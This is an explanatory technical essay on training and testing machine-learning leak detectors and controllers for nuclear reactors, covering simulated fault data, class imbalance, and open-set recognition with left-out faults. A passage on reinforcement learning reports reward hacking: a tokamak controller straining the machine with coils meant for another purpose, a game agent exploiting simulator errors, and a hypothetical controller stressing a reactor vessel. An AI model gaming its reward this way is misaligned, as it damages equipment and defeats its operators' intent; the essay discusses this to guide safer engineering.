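Researchers at Purdue University created abnormal data from their own small reactor, PUR-1. Their report to the NRC, *Characterizing Nuclear Cybersecurity States Using Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning* (Chatzidakis, Theos and colleagues, 2024), describes a dataset of 13.4 million normal readings and 418,080 abnormal ones from 67 plant signals. Each reading is the value of one signal at one moment. At one reading per signal per second, this is about 56 hours of normal operation and 1 hour 44 minutes of abnormal operation.

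This gives 32 normal readings for every abnormal one, which is a mild imbalance. The ratio in a power plant's records would be about six million to one, based on the earlier estimate for steam generator tube ruptures.

The team also had to stage the abnormal data, which included no coolant leaks. It took recordings of normal operation and switched the signal for the manual shutdown button from 0 to 1 every 20 seconds, leaving everything else unchanged, so that it looked as if an operator had pressed the button and the control rods had failed to drop. To imitate a cyberattack, the team pasted in readings from real shutdowns or flooded the network with traffic.

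The data is also less varied than it looks. The report lists 13 abnormal states with 104,520 plant readings each, but the total is 418,080, exactly four times that number. This is probably because flooding the network changes the network data but not the plant signals, so the 13 states contain only four different sets of plant readings.

Staging also introduced a false clue. The processor of a monitored computer was hotter while the team recorded normal data than while it recorded attacks, and a model that monitored the network learned to associate a hot processor with normal data. When the team tested the model on new attack data recorded while the processor was hot, the model classified all of it as normal. The team found the mistake because the model was a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose rules people can inspect.

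Simulated leak data can contain clues that are unrelated to the leak itself. In NPPAD, every accident starts 20 seconds into a run at full power. A model that can track elapsed time could score well by predicting a fault whenever a run has passed 20 seconds.

### Building a set of simulated leaks

To avoid such clues, engineers vary everything about the leak, whether or not it should affect the answer. They start by choosing a range for each quantity.

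*Break sizes* need to increase by a constant ratio. A leak can lose from 1 to about 500,000 gallons a minute. If engineers divide that range into 20 equally spaced sizes, the second smallest is over 26,000 gallons a minute. If each size is instead about double the one before, 20 sizes cover the same range and ten of them are below 1,000.

*Place* includes the hot leg, the cold leg, the line to the pressuriser, the steam generator tubes and the pump seals, in each loop. *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants* (2024) uses a data set in which each accident has 20 break sizes but always happens in loop 1. A model trained on this data could have trouble with the same break in loop 2.

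Training sets often lack variation in *power level*. That set and NPPAD contain only full-power runs. *A Composite Fault Diagnosis Model for NPPs Based on Bayesian-EfficientNet Module* (2024) used 50, 75 and 100 per cent power for six single faults, but only full power for its three fault combinations. The relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open at 9 per cent power, so none of the three sets would have included that accident.

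*Timing* means when the leak starts, both within the run and relative to other events, such as a change in power. The length of the run matters too. *An Unsupervised Learning-based Framework for Effective Representation Extraction of Reactor Accidents* (2022) used a Chinese system code to simulate 500 seconds of steady operation, followed by a break in the hot or cold leg, and recorded 38 readings twice a second for the next 100 seconds. That is long enough for a large break, but a leak of one gallon a minute would lose less than two gallons in that time, from a cooling system that holds tens of thousands.

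Sensor faults include readings that drift, freeze or disappear. *A Sensor Fault-Tolerant Accident Diagnosis System* combines them with accidents from a compact Korean simulator. Engineers can run each accident once and edit the recorded readings afterwards if the model only diagnoses leaks. If it controls the plant, they have to rerun the accident for every sensor fault, because a false reading changes the model's action, which changes how the accident unfolds.

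The number of runs grows quickly. Twenty sizes, 12 places, five power levels and ten timings make

20 × 12 × 5 × 10 = 12,000 runs.

Pairing each of these with each of 50 component failures, such as a pump that doesn't start, makes 600,000 combinations. The table shows how long one computer would need at one minute per run and at about 1.1 hours per run. The longer time is from Qi and colleagues, whose 1,217 runs took more than 1,350 hours.

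| Set | Runs | At 1 minute each | At 1.1 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks alone | 12,000 | 8 days | 1.5 years |
| Each leak with one of 50 failures | 600,000 | 417 days | 76 years |
| Each leak with two of 50 failures | 14.7 million | 28 years | 1,860 years |

A thousand computers would cut the 76 years of computing to four weeks, but adding a third failure would multiply the work by 16. Qi and colleagues left out every accident in which a safety system also fails, because such cases were "too numerous to cover". *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) uses 11,000 runs of the code MAAP, but even these cover only one family of accidents at one plant design.

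Engineers can get more out of each run by replacing the grid with Latin hypercube sampling. The grid above includes only 20 break sizes in its 12,000 runs. To plan 1,000 runs with Latin hypercube sampling, engineers divide each range into 1,000 slices and arrange the runs so that every slice of every range appears exactly once. The training data then includes 1,000 break sizes, 1,000 power levels and 1,000 timings. The method doesn't cover every combination, but it leaves no large gap in any single quantity. *An efficient methodology for the analysis and modeling of computer experiments* (2017) describes 1,000 runs of the French code CATHARE, chosen in this way, for a complete break of a pipe. The runs varied uncertain quantities in the physics, such as the friction between steam and water, as well as the plant's starting conditions.

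The output of a system code is too clean to use directly. Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025), in *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data*, report that real reactor data also contain noise, outliers, missing values, and differences in how operators handle the same situation. Adding the same random noise to every signal would imitate these data poorly. In the full Purdue recordings, 98 per cent of the outliers came from the 5.6 per cent of the data recorded while the reactor was operating, and all the missing values came from shutdown periods. *Anomaly Detection for Asynchronous Multivariate Time Series of Nuclear Power Plants* reports that flow and vibration signals are much noisier than temperatures, and that some sensors respond seconds later than others. An engineer can measure all these properties at the plant without waiting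 for a leak.

Engineers then compare some runs with experiments or real accidents and decide which runs to keep. Dropping runs can bias the data. *FactoryNet* (2026), for example, describes 37,500 simulated faults in robot arms, of which the team discarded 5,138 because they left no measurable trace. This kept wrong labels out of the data, but the team acknowledges that it also tilted the set towards faults that are easy to detect. If engineers discarded leaks for the same reason, they would lose the small leaks that the normal controls hide, which are the ones operators most need help detecting.

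### From the simulator to the plant

A system code can only produce behaviour that follows from its equations and inputs. The equations that Qi and colleagues give for PCTRAN divide the coolant into two regions, one for the water and steam in the pressuriser and one for all the other water. In the second region,

change in mass = injected water − flow into the pressuriser − leak flow.

All the water in this region has the same temperature, so two leaks with the same flow differ only in how much heat the escaping water carries away, wherever they are. Judging by these equations alone, simulating leaks at 12 places in the region would give nearly the same readings each time, and a model could not learn from them to tell the places apart. This may not matter for other uses of PCTRAN, which Qi and colleagues report accurately reproduced the main readings from Three Mile Island.

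A simulator's omissions also limit which accidents it can produce. In a typical leak run, the engineer specifies the hole and the code calculates what the water does. The run won't include acid slowly eating through a reactor vessel, as at Davis-Besse, unless somebody adds it. More runs don't help, because each has the same omission. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) notes that such errors pass into the trained model and that simplification is a major cause. Testing won't reveal these errors if the test data come from the same simulator, as they often do. In the study with 20 break sizes, for instance, the researchers split one collection of simulated data into training, validation and test sets in the ratio 6:2:2.

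Researchers have to test on real data to measure how much accuracy a model loses by training on simulations. *RealPDEBench* (2026) compares models trained on simulations of physical systems with models trained on measurements of the same systems. On real test data, training on measurements reduced the error by 9 to 79 per cent, even though the simulations had matching physical settings.

In *FactoryNet*, a model trained only on simulated robots identified which stage of a task a real robot had reached with 67 to 76 per cent of the accuracy of a model trained on real data. But the same approach found no detectable signal for faults on the real robots in any arrangement the team tried. The team then adjusted the simulator to match one fault, an unexpected change in the weight a robot was carrying, and the score for detecting it rose from 0.61 to between 0.91 and 0.98. This score is the chance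 that the model ranks a random faulty run above a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

This work was on robot arms, and the team calls the adjustment a case study of one fault on one robot. But the result is discouraging for leaks. The team needed real examples of the fault to adjust the simulator, and a plant owner has none for a medium-sized pipe break. The adjustment also did not carry over to a second robot.

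Several groups have used domain adaptation to detect faults in a plant without labelled examples from that plant. A model trains on labelled data from one source and learns to represent data from a second source in the same way, so that what it learned about faults might carry over. Wood, Montana and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Adaptation for Fault Detection in Civil Nuclear Plants*, found that a model could detect a loss-of-coolant accident in a second plant without having seen an example from it. Both plants were computer models, so the result shows transfer only from one simulation to another. *Machine learning for analysis of real nuclear plant data* (2022) adapts a simulation-trained model to measurements from two real reactors, but those measurements weren't labelled for disturbances, so it is hard to tell how often the model was right. In the *FactoryNet* experiments, aligning simulated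 and real data in a similar way made no difference to fault detection.

Cho and Lee, in *Robust Abnormality Diagnosis Model Considering Nuclear Power Plants Data Trends*, warn that models trained on a simulator may perform worse at a real plant, and set out to test such a model on real data. That is the right comparison, but there is almost no real data on large leaks. It therefore seems sensible to use simulated data as a supplement, as Adelard suggests. Adelard expects it to be difficult to build confidence in a model trained only on simulated data, because nobody understands well how even small simplifications in a simulation affect the result.

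When a model does fail at the plant, the remedy depends on the cause. *Physical AI* (2026), which is about robots, distinguishes several kinds of gap between simulation and reality. Applied to a leak, they might look like this:

| Gap | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The real leak loses water faster than the simulated one | Correct the physics |
| Distribution | The leak happens at 9 per cent power, and all training was at full power | Add runs at low power |
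| Objective | The simulator counts a recovered water level as success while the leak continues | Redefine success and retrain |

All three are more serious for a controller than for a diagnostic display, because a controller's mistakes change the state of the plant. The new state can be further from anything in the controller's training, where it is likely to make more mistakes.

### Training on too many leaks, and correcting for it

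Even with enough simulated leaks, engineers must decide how many to mix with the normal data. The model judges short stretches of readings, called windows, one at a time. If only 1 in 10,000 windows contains a leak, always answering "normal" would almost always be right, as with the tube ruptures, so training would do little to move the model away from that answer.

One solution is oversampling, in which engineers repeat the leak windows or add new ones until leaks make up, say, half the set. Another is to leave the data alone and make mistakes on leaks count for more. During training, the model adjusts itself to reduce a total penalty, or loss:

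loss = − Σ *w* × log(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer for a window, and *w* is the weight of that type of window. With *w* = 1 for normal windows and *w* = 9,999 for leaks, the two types count equally. Repeating each leak window 9,999 times has the same effect on the sum. Neither method adds information, so a model can memorise a handful of leaks. New simulated runs are better than copies if they are realistic.

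To test how much the mix matters, the Purdue team trained models with between 1 and 30 normal windows for each abnormal one and tested them all at 30 to 1. A simple model, logistic regression, did best at around 10 to 1. Beyond that it raised fewer false alarms but missed more abnormal events. The random forest's results hardly changed. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the mix from the effect of more data, because the team changed the ratio by adding normal windows. But when the team held the ratio at 30 to 1 and added both normal and abnormal windows, the random forest improved.

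Adelard generally recommends that training data match the proportions of real operation, but it makes an exception for cases where a failure would be dangerous. For example, a leak monitor's training data "might overrepresent different types of leaks". This helps the model learn to recognise leaks, but it distorts the model's probabilities.

The size of the distortion follows from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 99 per cent means odds of 99 to 1. To convert the model's odds into real ones, multiply them by the real odds of a leak and divide by the odds in the training data:

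real odds = reported odds × (real leak odds / training leak odds)

If half the training windows were leaks, the training odds were 1. If leaks really fill 1 window in 10,000, the real odds are 1/9,999. A report of 99 per cent then means odds of

99 × (1/9,999) / 1 = 0.0099,

which is a probability of about 1 per cent. The table gives the result for other reports, and for the much rarer tube rupture, at one window in six million.

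| Model reports | Real probability, leaks in 1 of 10,000 windows | Real probability, leaks in 1 of 6 million windows |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09% | 0.00015% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0017% |
| 99.9% | 9% | 0.017% |
| 99.99% | 50% | 0.17% |

Without the correction, false alarms would far outnumber real ones. In a million windows, 100 of them with leaks, a detector that catches 99 per cent of leak windows and wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal ones would raise 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. At one window a minute, that is about 14 false alarms a day, and operators would soon stop paying attention. Requiring several alarms in a row would help, since a leak persists, but the benefit is limited because the cause of a false alarm, such as a pump starting up, often persists into the next minute too.

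A corrected probability of 1 per cent can still justify an alarm. It is worth raising one when

real odds of a leak > cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed leak.

At odds of 0.0099, this holds if missing a leak is more than about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If the alarm only asks an operator to check the water balance, a false alarm takes a few minutes of work, and a 1 per cent chance of a leak is enough to justify it. If the alarm shuts down the reactor, a false one may lose a day's electricity and put some stress on the equipment. Adelard warns that extra shutdowns could cancel the benefit of having the model. The same model may therefore need a much higher threshold when it controls the plant than when it advises people.

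Engineers can therefore over-represent leaks in the training data and still limit false alarms, as long as they correct the model's output before they set the threshold. But the correction needs a figure for how often leaks really happen, which for large breaks is an expert estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. It also assumes that the reported 99 per cent was accurate for the training mix and that real leaks look like the simulated ones. Adelard finds little evidence that such models' confidence values match their chances of being right, and advises against relying on them in operation. Engineers can check these values against test data, but for leaks those data are mostly simulated.

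### Reinforcement learning with broken equipment

For reinforcement learning, engineers have to put the faults into the simulator itself. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) has a compact way to do this for a floating robot with eight thrusters. The thrust that each one delivers is

applied thrust = *s* × command + *δ*.

A healthy thruster has *s* = 1 and *δ* = 0, and a dead one has *s* = 0. For a partly blocked thruster, the simulator picks a random *s* between 0 and 1. For one stuck on, *s* stays at 1 and *δ* takes a random value up to 1. Training begins without faults and gradually allows up to four at once, so the robot can learn to steer before it has to cope with damage.

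The same formula would work for a reactor's make-up valve. If the controller commands 40 per cent of full flow, a half-blocked valve with *s* = 0.5 delivers 20 per cent, and a stuck valve with *δ* = 0.3 delivers 70 per cent. A coolant leak needs a separate term in the water balance because a leak isn't a fault in anything the controller commands.

Engineers can also randomise the rest of the simulator, for example by drawing new values for pump wear, sensor delay and leak flow at the start of each attempt. A controller that does well across the whole range is less likely to depend on one wrong value. Randomising doesn't help with physics that the simulator lacks, because there is no value to vary. Testing the trained controller in a changed simulator is also useful. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026) tested a fusion controller in simulation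 with biased measurements and a different physics model.

The mix of faults in training also affects controllers. If a leak occurs in half of a controller's training attempts, it may learn to keep extra water in the loop at all times in case of a leak. Bayes' rule offers no simple correction, because the controller's output is a valve position, not a probability, so engineers have to check its normal operation separately.

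A harder problem is that the controller optimises its reward and nothing else. For example, researchers at the Swiss Plasma Center trained a reinforcement learning controller to run the coils of a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. In an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, recalls that the controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. It did so partly with coils that were there for another purpose, and using them this way put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine.

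A human engineer would have known not to do this, but nothing in the controller's training ruled it out. The physicists feared the strategy would eventually break the machine and asked the team not to use it again. The team retrained the controller without letting it operate those coils, and the new version also controlled the plasma.

The problem in this fusion example could also arise in a leaking fission reactor. Cold emergency water can severely stress the steel of a hot reactor vessel. If the reward depends only on how fast the water level recovers, and the simulator doesn't calculate stress in the steel, the highest-scoring strategy is to inject cold water as fast as possible. The training score would not reveal the problem. Engineers could add a penalty for stress, but they would have to model the stress first, and a large enough reward elsewhere could outweigh the penalty. Removing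 the action, as the tokamak team did, is more reliable, but a leaking reactor sometimes needs full injection. A limit on how fast the controller may change the flow, enforced by separate equipment, might be a reasonable compromise.

Controllers can also exploit mistakes in the simulator. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a model to imitate the video game Doom, then trained a player inside the imitation. The player found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting fireballs, but this worked only in the imitation. Plant engineers have a strong incentive to train controllers inside a learned imitation of a system code, because it can run in a fraction of the time, which would make those 600,000 runs practical. But a controller trained this way may find strategies that depend on the imitation's errors, so engineers need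 to check its actions in the original code and check that code against experiments.

In one study of reactor control, training on more simulated data made a model much more accurate. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, trained a small language model to choose control rod movements that bring a simulated reactor to a requested power. With 1,000 training scenarios, the model came within 1 per cent of the target in 6 per cent of trials. With 100,000, it did so in 92 per cent, and power errors of more than 10 per cent disappeared. After some adaptation, it also succeeded in more than 94 per cent of trials on a second, simpler simulator.

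Lee and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning, arguing that it needs too much trial and error and that nobody can simulate every unusual case in advance. The second objection also applies to their own language model. All the scenarios were of normal operation with working sensors, and the team states that its results do not yet cover abnormal conditions or sensor faults. The reinforcement learning model that helped to adjust PUR-1's power in 2026 likewise dealt only with small fluctuations. Training the language model on a hundred times more data made it far better at the task it had practised, but the results don't show how it would respond to a leak.

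## Testing the model on faults left out of its training

Engineers can't test a model on a fault nobody has thought of, but they can imitate one by leaving a known fault out of the training data. For example, they might train the model on every fault except tube ruptures, then test it on a tube rupture. The model's response to this *left-out fault* gives some idea of how it would respond to a fault nobody has thought of.

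Most published tests of this kind use classifiers, models that identify the fault behind a set of readings. Their weakness is clear from the arithmetic.

### Why a classifier gives a new fault an old name

A classifier calculates one score for each fault in its training data. A formula called softmax then turns the scores *v* into probabilities:

probability of fault *k* = exp(*vₖ*) / Σ exp(*vⱼ*)

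The sum covers only the known faults, so their probabilities always add up to 1 and the model can't assign any probability to another explanation. Suppose engineers train a model on tube ruptures and on steam line breaks, in which a pipe carrying steam to the turbine fails. They then give it readings from a LOCA. If the scores are 2 for a tube rupture and 1 for a steam line break, the model reports a tube rupture with a probability of 73 per cent.

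Ignoring any answer below, say, 90 per cent often fails to screen out unfamiliar faults, because the model can be confident about readings unlike any it was trained on. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a very common type, are almost always confident about inputs far from their training data. A ReLU network calculates its scores from straight-line pieces. If the readings keep moving away from the training data in one direction, each score eventually changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the top two usually keeps growing. Ten times further out, scores of 2 and 1 might become 20 and 10, and the model would report a tube rupture with a probability of 99.995 per cent.

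Sensors in industrial plants have limited ranges, so real readings can't be infinitely far from the training data, but the problem also occurs at ordinary distances. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) describes an electronic nose that identifies plant diseases by smell. When the researchers left one disease at a time out of training, the network was more confident about two of the left-out diseases than about the ones it knew, so no confidence threshold would have separated those two from the known diseases.

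Bartal, Lin and Uhrig (1995) argued that a classifier at a nuclear plant should label unfamiliar events "don't-know", and that this requires a measure of how close new data are to its training set. *Accident diagnosis algorithm with untrained accident identification during power-increasing operation* (2020) added an autoencoder to detect unfamiliar events. This is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, usually doing so badly when the input is unlike its training data. Classification that allows "unknown" as an answer is called *open-set recognition*.

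### The procedure and its two error rates

A left-out-fault test has five steps:

1. Remove every run of one fault from the training data.
2. Train the classifier on the remaining faults.
3. Set the rule for answering "unknown", without using the left-out fault.
4. Give the model the left-out fault, together with new runs of the known faults, and count the mistakes.
5. Put the fault back, remove a different one, and start again.

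The count in step 4 needs two error rates. Li, Atoui and Li (2025), in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, call them the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate:

false acceptance rate = unknown samples given a known name / all unknown samples

false rejection rate = known samples called unknown / all known samples

Neither rate is meaningful without the other, because a model that labels every input unknown has a false acceptance rate of zero. The two errors also have different consequences. A false acceptance during a leak could lead operators to follow the wrong procedure, whereas a false rejection, like any false alarm, gives them an extra check to do.

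An AI controller that outputs only a valve position needs an additional model to flag a fault as unknown. Engineers can still leave a fault out of the controller's training, simulate that fault with the controller in charge, and record whether pressure, level and temperature stay within their limits. Comparing the results with those of a second controller that did train on the fault would show how much worse the first performs without those examples.

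### How OpenMax works

OpenMax is the usual baseline in this field. Bendale and Boult (2015) introduced it for image recognition in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*. It leaves the trained network unchanged and replaces the final softmax step. The slightly simpler version below comes from *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*, in which Kim, Chae and Koo (2024) describe using it at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) for reactor accidents.

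Engineers first do some preparation with the training data:

1. They run the data through the finished network and keep the samples that it classifies correctly. Each sample gives a list of scores **v**, one score per known fault.
2. For each fault *k*, they average these lists to get a class mean **μ***ₖ*.
3. They measure how far each sample lies from the mean of its own class. The KAERI team multiplies the ordinary straight-line distance by (1 − cos *θ*), where *θ* is the angle between **v** and **μ***ₖ*.
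4. They take the *η* largest distances for each fault and fit a Weibull distribution, a curve that statisticians often use for extreme values:

*Fₖ*(*d*) = 1 − exp(−((*d* − *τ*) / *λ*)^*κ*)

Here *τ* shifts the curve, *λ* stretches it and *κ* sets its shape, and each fault has its own values for all three. The method treats *Fₖ*(*d*) as the probability that a sample at distance *d* is an outlier, meaning it doesn't belong to fault *k*. With *τ* = 0, *λ* = 2 and *κ* = 3, for instance, that probability is 12 per cent at a distance of 1, 63 per cent at 2 and 97 per cent at 3.

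In use, the method calculates the scores for a new sample, measures its distance from every class mean, and looks up the outlier probability *ωₖ* = *Fₖ*(*dₖ*) for each fault. It then moves that share of each fault's score to a new "unknown" score:

revised score of fault *k* = (1 − *ωₖ*) × *vₖ*

unknown score = Σ *ωₖ* × *vₖ*

Finally, it applies softmax to all the revised scores, including the score for "unknown". The table shows the calculation for two made-up samples, using a model trained on two faults.

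| | Ordinary LOCA | New fault |
|---|---|---|
| Scores (LOCA, tube rupture) | 6, 1 | 9, 4 |
| Softmax answer | LOCA, 99.3% | LOCA, 99.3% |
| Outlier probabilities | 0.02, 1.00 | 0.90, 1.00 |
| Revised scores | 5.88, 0 | 0.90, 0 |
| Unknown score | 1.12 | 12.10 |
| OpenMax answer | LOCA, 98.9% | Unknown, over 99.9% |

Softmax gives both samples the same probabilities because it depends only on the difference between the scores, which is 5 in each case. OpenMax also uses the values of the scores, and no LOCA in the training data had scores near 9 and 4.

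The original method has two more settings, *α* and *ε*. It revises only the *α* highest-scoring classes, and it rejects a sample if the highest final probability is below *ε*. This threshold is useful when all the scores are close to zero, because there is then almost nothing to move to the unknown score and the final probabilities are all similar.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a network trained to recognize 1,000 kinds of image. They used 50,000 images of those kinds, 15,000 of other kinds, and 15,000 artificial patterns designed to fool such networks. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold. It was unlikely to reject an unknown class that differed only slightly from a known one, such as another type of shark. Bendale and Boult also say that tuning the threshold over all possible unknowns "cannot be done experimentally".

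### Leaving out a coolant leak

The KAERI experiment is a good example because LOCAs were among the accidents it left out of training. Kim and colleagues simulated LOCAs, steam generator tube ruptures and steam line breaks in a three-loop pressurised-water reactor. They left out each type of accident in turn and, each time, trained three networks that differed only in their activation function, the simple formula that every unit applies to its input. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, ELU makes them level off smoothly at a small negative value, and tanh maps every value to the range from −1 to 1.

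All nine networks classified the accidents in their training with 100 per cent accuracy. The table shows how often each network, with OpenMax added, rejected the accident left out of its training.

| Left-out accident | ELU | tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam line break | 99.06% | 89.38% | 37.77% |
| Tube rupture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LOCA | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adding OpenMax cost little on the known accidents. Accuracy on any one of them fell by at most 1.43 percentage points.

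The steam line row is the most informative because the ReLU network scored perfectly on the known accidents but mistook 62 per cent of the steam line break samples for leaks or tube ruptures. The team does not know why the activation function made such a difference. The result of Hein and colleagues does not seem to explain it, since the ReLU networks did perfectly in the other two rows. Luck in training could account for some of the gap, because there was only one network per combination.

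The perfect LOCA row looks very encouraging, but several features of the experiment made it easier than a real unlisted leak would be.

The samples are far from independent because they overlap heavily. The team simulated LOCAs with five break sizes in three loops, in either the hot or the cold leg, which makes 30 runs. It cut each run into 31 five-minute windows, each starting ten seconds after the one before, to get 930 LOCA samples. Neighbouring windows therefore share 290 of their 300 seconds. The team then divided the windows, rather than the runs, into training, validation and test sets in the ratio 70:15:15. If it did this at random, about 91 per cent of the test windows from the middle of a run had an immediate neighbour in the training set. The 100 per cent accuracy on known accidents is therefore weak evidence of how the networks would handle a new break. The left-out accidents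 don't have this problem, as none of their windows were in training, but there are only three of them, however many windows the team cut from each.

The team also used the left-out accident to choose OpenMax's setting *η*. With a higher *η*, OpenMax generally detects more unknown accidents but wrongly rejects more known ones. The researchers tried a range of values and reported the one with the best average accuracy, which included accuracy on the left-out accident. A plant owner can't do this for an unlisted fault because, as the researchers acknowledge, data on unexpected situations are generally unavailable. They suggest choosing *η* by treating a known accident as unknown.

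The smallest LOCA in the test was a 15-square-centimetre hole, which would leak roughly 1,200 gallons a minute at the rate assumed earlier for the public NPPAD data. Each simulation began when the reactor shut down, and the windows came from five to fifteen minutes later. The protection system had already acted by then, so the test included none of the small leaks that stay within its limits. The test also had no "normal" class, so we can't tell from the results how often the networks would reject ordinary operation.

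The choice of sensors may have helped too. The 19 signals included radiation in the containment, which a tube rupture leaves unchanged. With LOCAs left out of training, this reading probably stayed close to normal, so a LOCA would have stood out at once. An unlisted fault may have no sensor that reveals it so clearly.

### Separate unknown faults for tuning and testing

Tuning the model on one set of unknown faults and testing it on another avoids the problem with *η*. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026) at the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea did this in *Towards Open-Set Fault Diagnosis for Reactor Coolant Pumps under Unknown Fault Conditions*. Their model diagnoses faults in a reactor's coolant pumps from the vibration of the pump shaft. It represents the shaft's path as one image and the repeating patterns in its movement as two more.

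The model has a separate autoencoder for each known condition, which learns to rebuild that condition's features accurately and those of the other conditions badly. If no autoencoder rebuilds a new sample well, and the classifier's highest probability is also low, the model labels the sample unknown.

The team ran the experiment on simulated vibration and on measurements from a laboratory test bench:

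| | Simulation | Test bench |
|---|---|---|
| Known conditions | Normal, unbalanced shaft, heavy preload, mild preload | Normal, unbalance, misalignment |
| Unknown faults for tuning | Angular misalignment, oil whirl | Oil whirl |
| Unknown faults for testing | Combined misalignment, oil whirl with heavy or mild unbalance | Rubbing |
| Test accuracy, softmax with a threshold | 76.1% | 79.9% |
| Test accuracy, OpenMax | 91.6% | 97.0% |
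| Test accuracy, new model | 99.7% | 99.0% |

Preload is a steady sideways force on the shaft, and oil whirl is an instability in the oil film of its bearing.

These results are more convincing than KAERI's on tuning, especially those in the test-bench column. In the simulation, the test faults were similar to the faults used for tuning. The model was tuned on oil whirl and trained on unbalance, and two of the three test faults combined oil whirl with unbalance. Rubbing, where the shaft touches a stationary part, differs more from oil whirl than those combinations do.

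The accuracy figures combine known and unknown samples, so they don't show separately how often the model missed the unknown fault and how often it wrongly rejected known samples. On the test bench, an accuracy of 99.0 per cent on 800 samples means about eight mistakes. If a quarter of the samples were of rubbing, the unknown fault, and all eight mistakes were missed cases of it, the model missed 4 per cent of the rubbing samples. If all eight were known samples wrongly rejected, it missed none.

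The results also depended heavily on the form of the data. With only the image of the shaft's path, the new model's accuracy on the simulated faults fell from 99.7 to 85.6 per cent, and OpenMax's fell from 91.6 to 67.8. Kim and colleagues say the study does not cover conditions in a real nuclear plant.

### Some faults are much harder to reject

The results for any method can vary widely depending on which fault is left out. Li and colleagues show this with the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a benchmark since the 1990s. They left out three faults, one at a time, and tested six pairs of operating modes for each. An operating mode is a combination of product mix and production rate.

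| Left-out fault | OpenMax accuracy | New method's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a feed | 92–94% | 97–99% |
| Random changes in condenser cooling-water temperature | 54–89% | 98–99% |
| Fault 20, whose cause the benchmark does not disclose | 54–67% | 97–98% |

OpenMax's lowest scores are worse than they look, because a model could score about as well without rejecting any unknown samples. The test set contained a tenth of the samples from each of the 13 known conditions and all the samples of the left-out fault. If every condition started with the same number of samples, known ones made up 1.3 / 2.3, or 57 per cent, of the test set. A model that named all of these correctly and rejected no unknown samples would therefore score 57 per cent.

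On average, OpenMax wrongly rejected only 1.5 per cent of known samples but accepted more than half of the unknown ones, so the first figure alone would make it look more reliable than it was.

Li and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the operating modes. The same fault produces different readings in different modes, so its samples form separate clusters, and the class mean can fall in the empty space between them. An unknown fault that lands there looks like a perfect example of the known fault. Their method gives each fault one centre per cluster. When they used a single centre per fault instead, accuracy in the worst case fell from 97 to 57 per cent.

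Engineers have good reason to simulate each leak at several power levels, but this spreads out the data in each class and makes the single mean that OpenMax uses to represent the class less suitable. Testing only at full power would not reveal this problem.

The new method kept false acceptances to 1.28 per cent and false rejections to 1.12 per cent on the simulated chemical plant. If a monitor judged one window every three minutes, that false rejection rate would mean about five false "unknown" answers a day, which is probably tolerable if each one only prompts an operator to look. Li and colleagues also tested the method on a real heating and cooling rig with two faults, a blocked pump and a blocked pipe. Its accuracy was above 99 per cent whichever fault they left out of training, compared with 36 and 60 per cent for OpenMax.

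Other recent work reports similar gains. In *Adaptive Unknown Fault Detection and Few-Shot Continual Learning for Condition Monitoring* (2026), a monitor for ultrasonic welding machines detected every sample from a damaged tool left out of its training and classified 94 per cent of the known samples correctly. In *基于 L-D 对抗神经网络框架的热工系统开放集事故诊断研究* (2026), a study of open-set accident diagnosis from Harbin Engineering University, Hu, Xu and colleagues trained two networks against each other to separate out the features of unknown faults. They used simulated accidents at an AP1000 reactor and measurements from a thermal test rig, and report accuracy on unknown faults 5 to 15 per cent better than with OpenMax and another older method.

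OpenMax's results therefore no longer indicate the best that such models can do. But most of the newer methods have been tested on only one or a few left-out faults each, and an easy fault can be misleading. If Li and colleagues had left out only the loss of feed in their Tennessee Eastman tests, OpenMax would have looked nearly as good as their own method.

### How well a left-out fault represents an unlisted one

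Engineers know about a left-out fault when they choose the sensors, the length of the windows and the scaling of the readings, so they can make choices that suit it. They can't choose sensors to suit a fault they haven't listed. KAERI's team chose 19 signals that it considered important for diagnosing accidents, and all three accidents were already on its list.

In the worst case, an unlisted fault produces the same readings as normal operation. No rule for answering "unknown" can then help, because the model will give that answer exactly as often as it does in normal operation, perhaps 1 per cent of the time. The acid corrosion at Davis-Besse came close to this in the main loop readings. A left-out-fault test is unlikely to include such a case, since engineers normally test with faults they know their sensors can detect.

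An unlisted fault can also resemble a listed one. Bendale and Boult's warning about types of shark applies here, because a leak in an unexpected place may look so much like an ordinary LOCA that the model classifies it as one. Sometimes that is the right answer, as when engineers leave out one break size and want the model to recognise the leak rather than reject it. The same classification is dangerous when the new fault needs a different response, as a tube rupture does. Leaving out whole accident types tests the easier cases, so it makes sense also to leave out faults that look like known ones but call for different actions.

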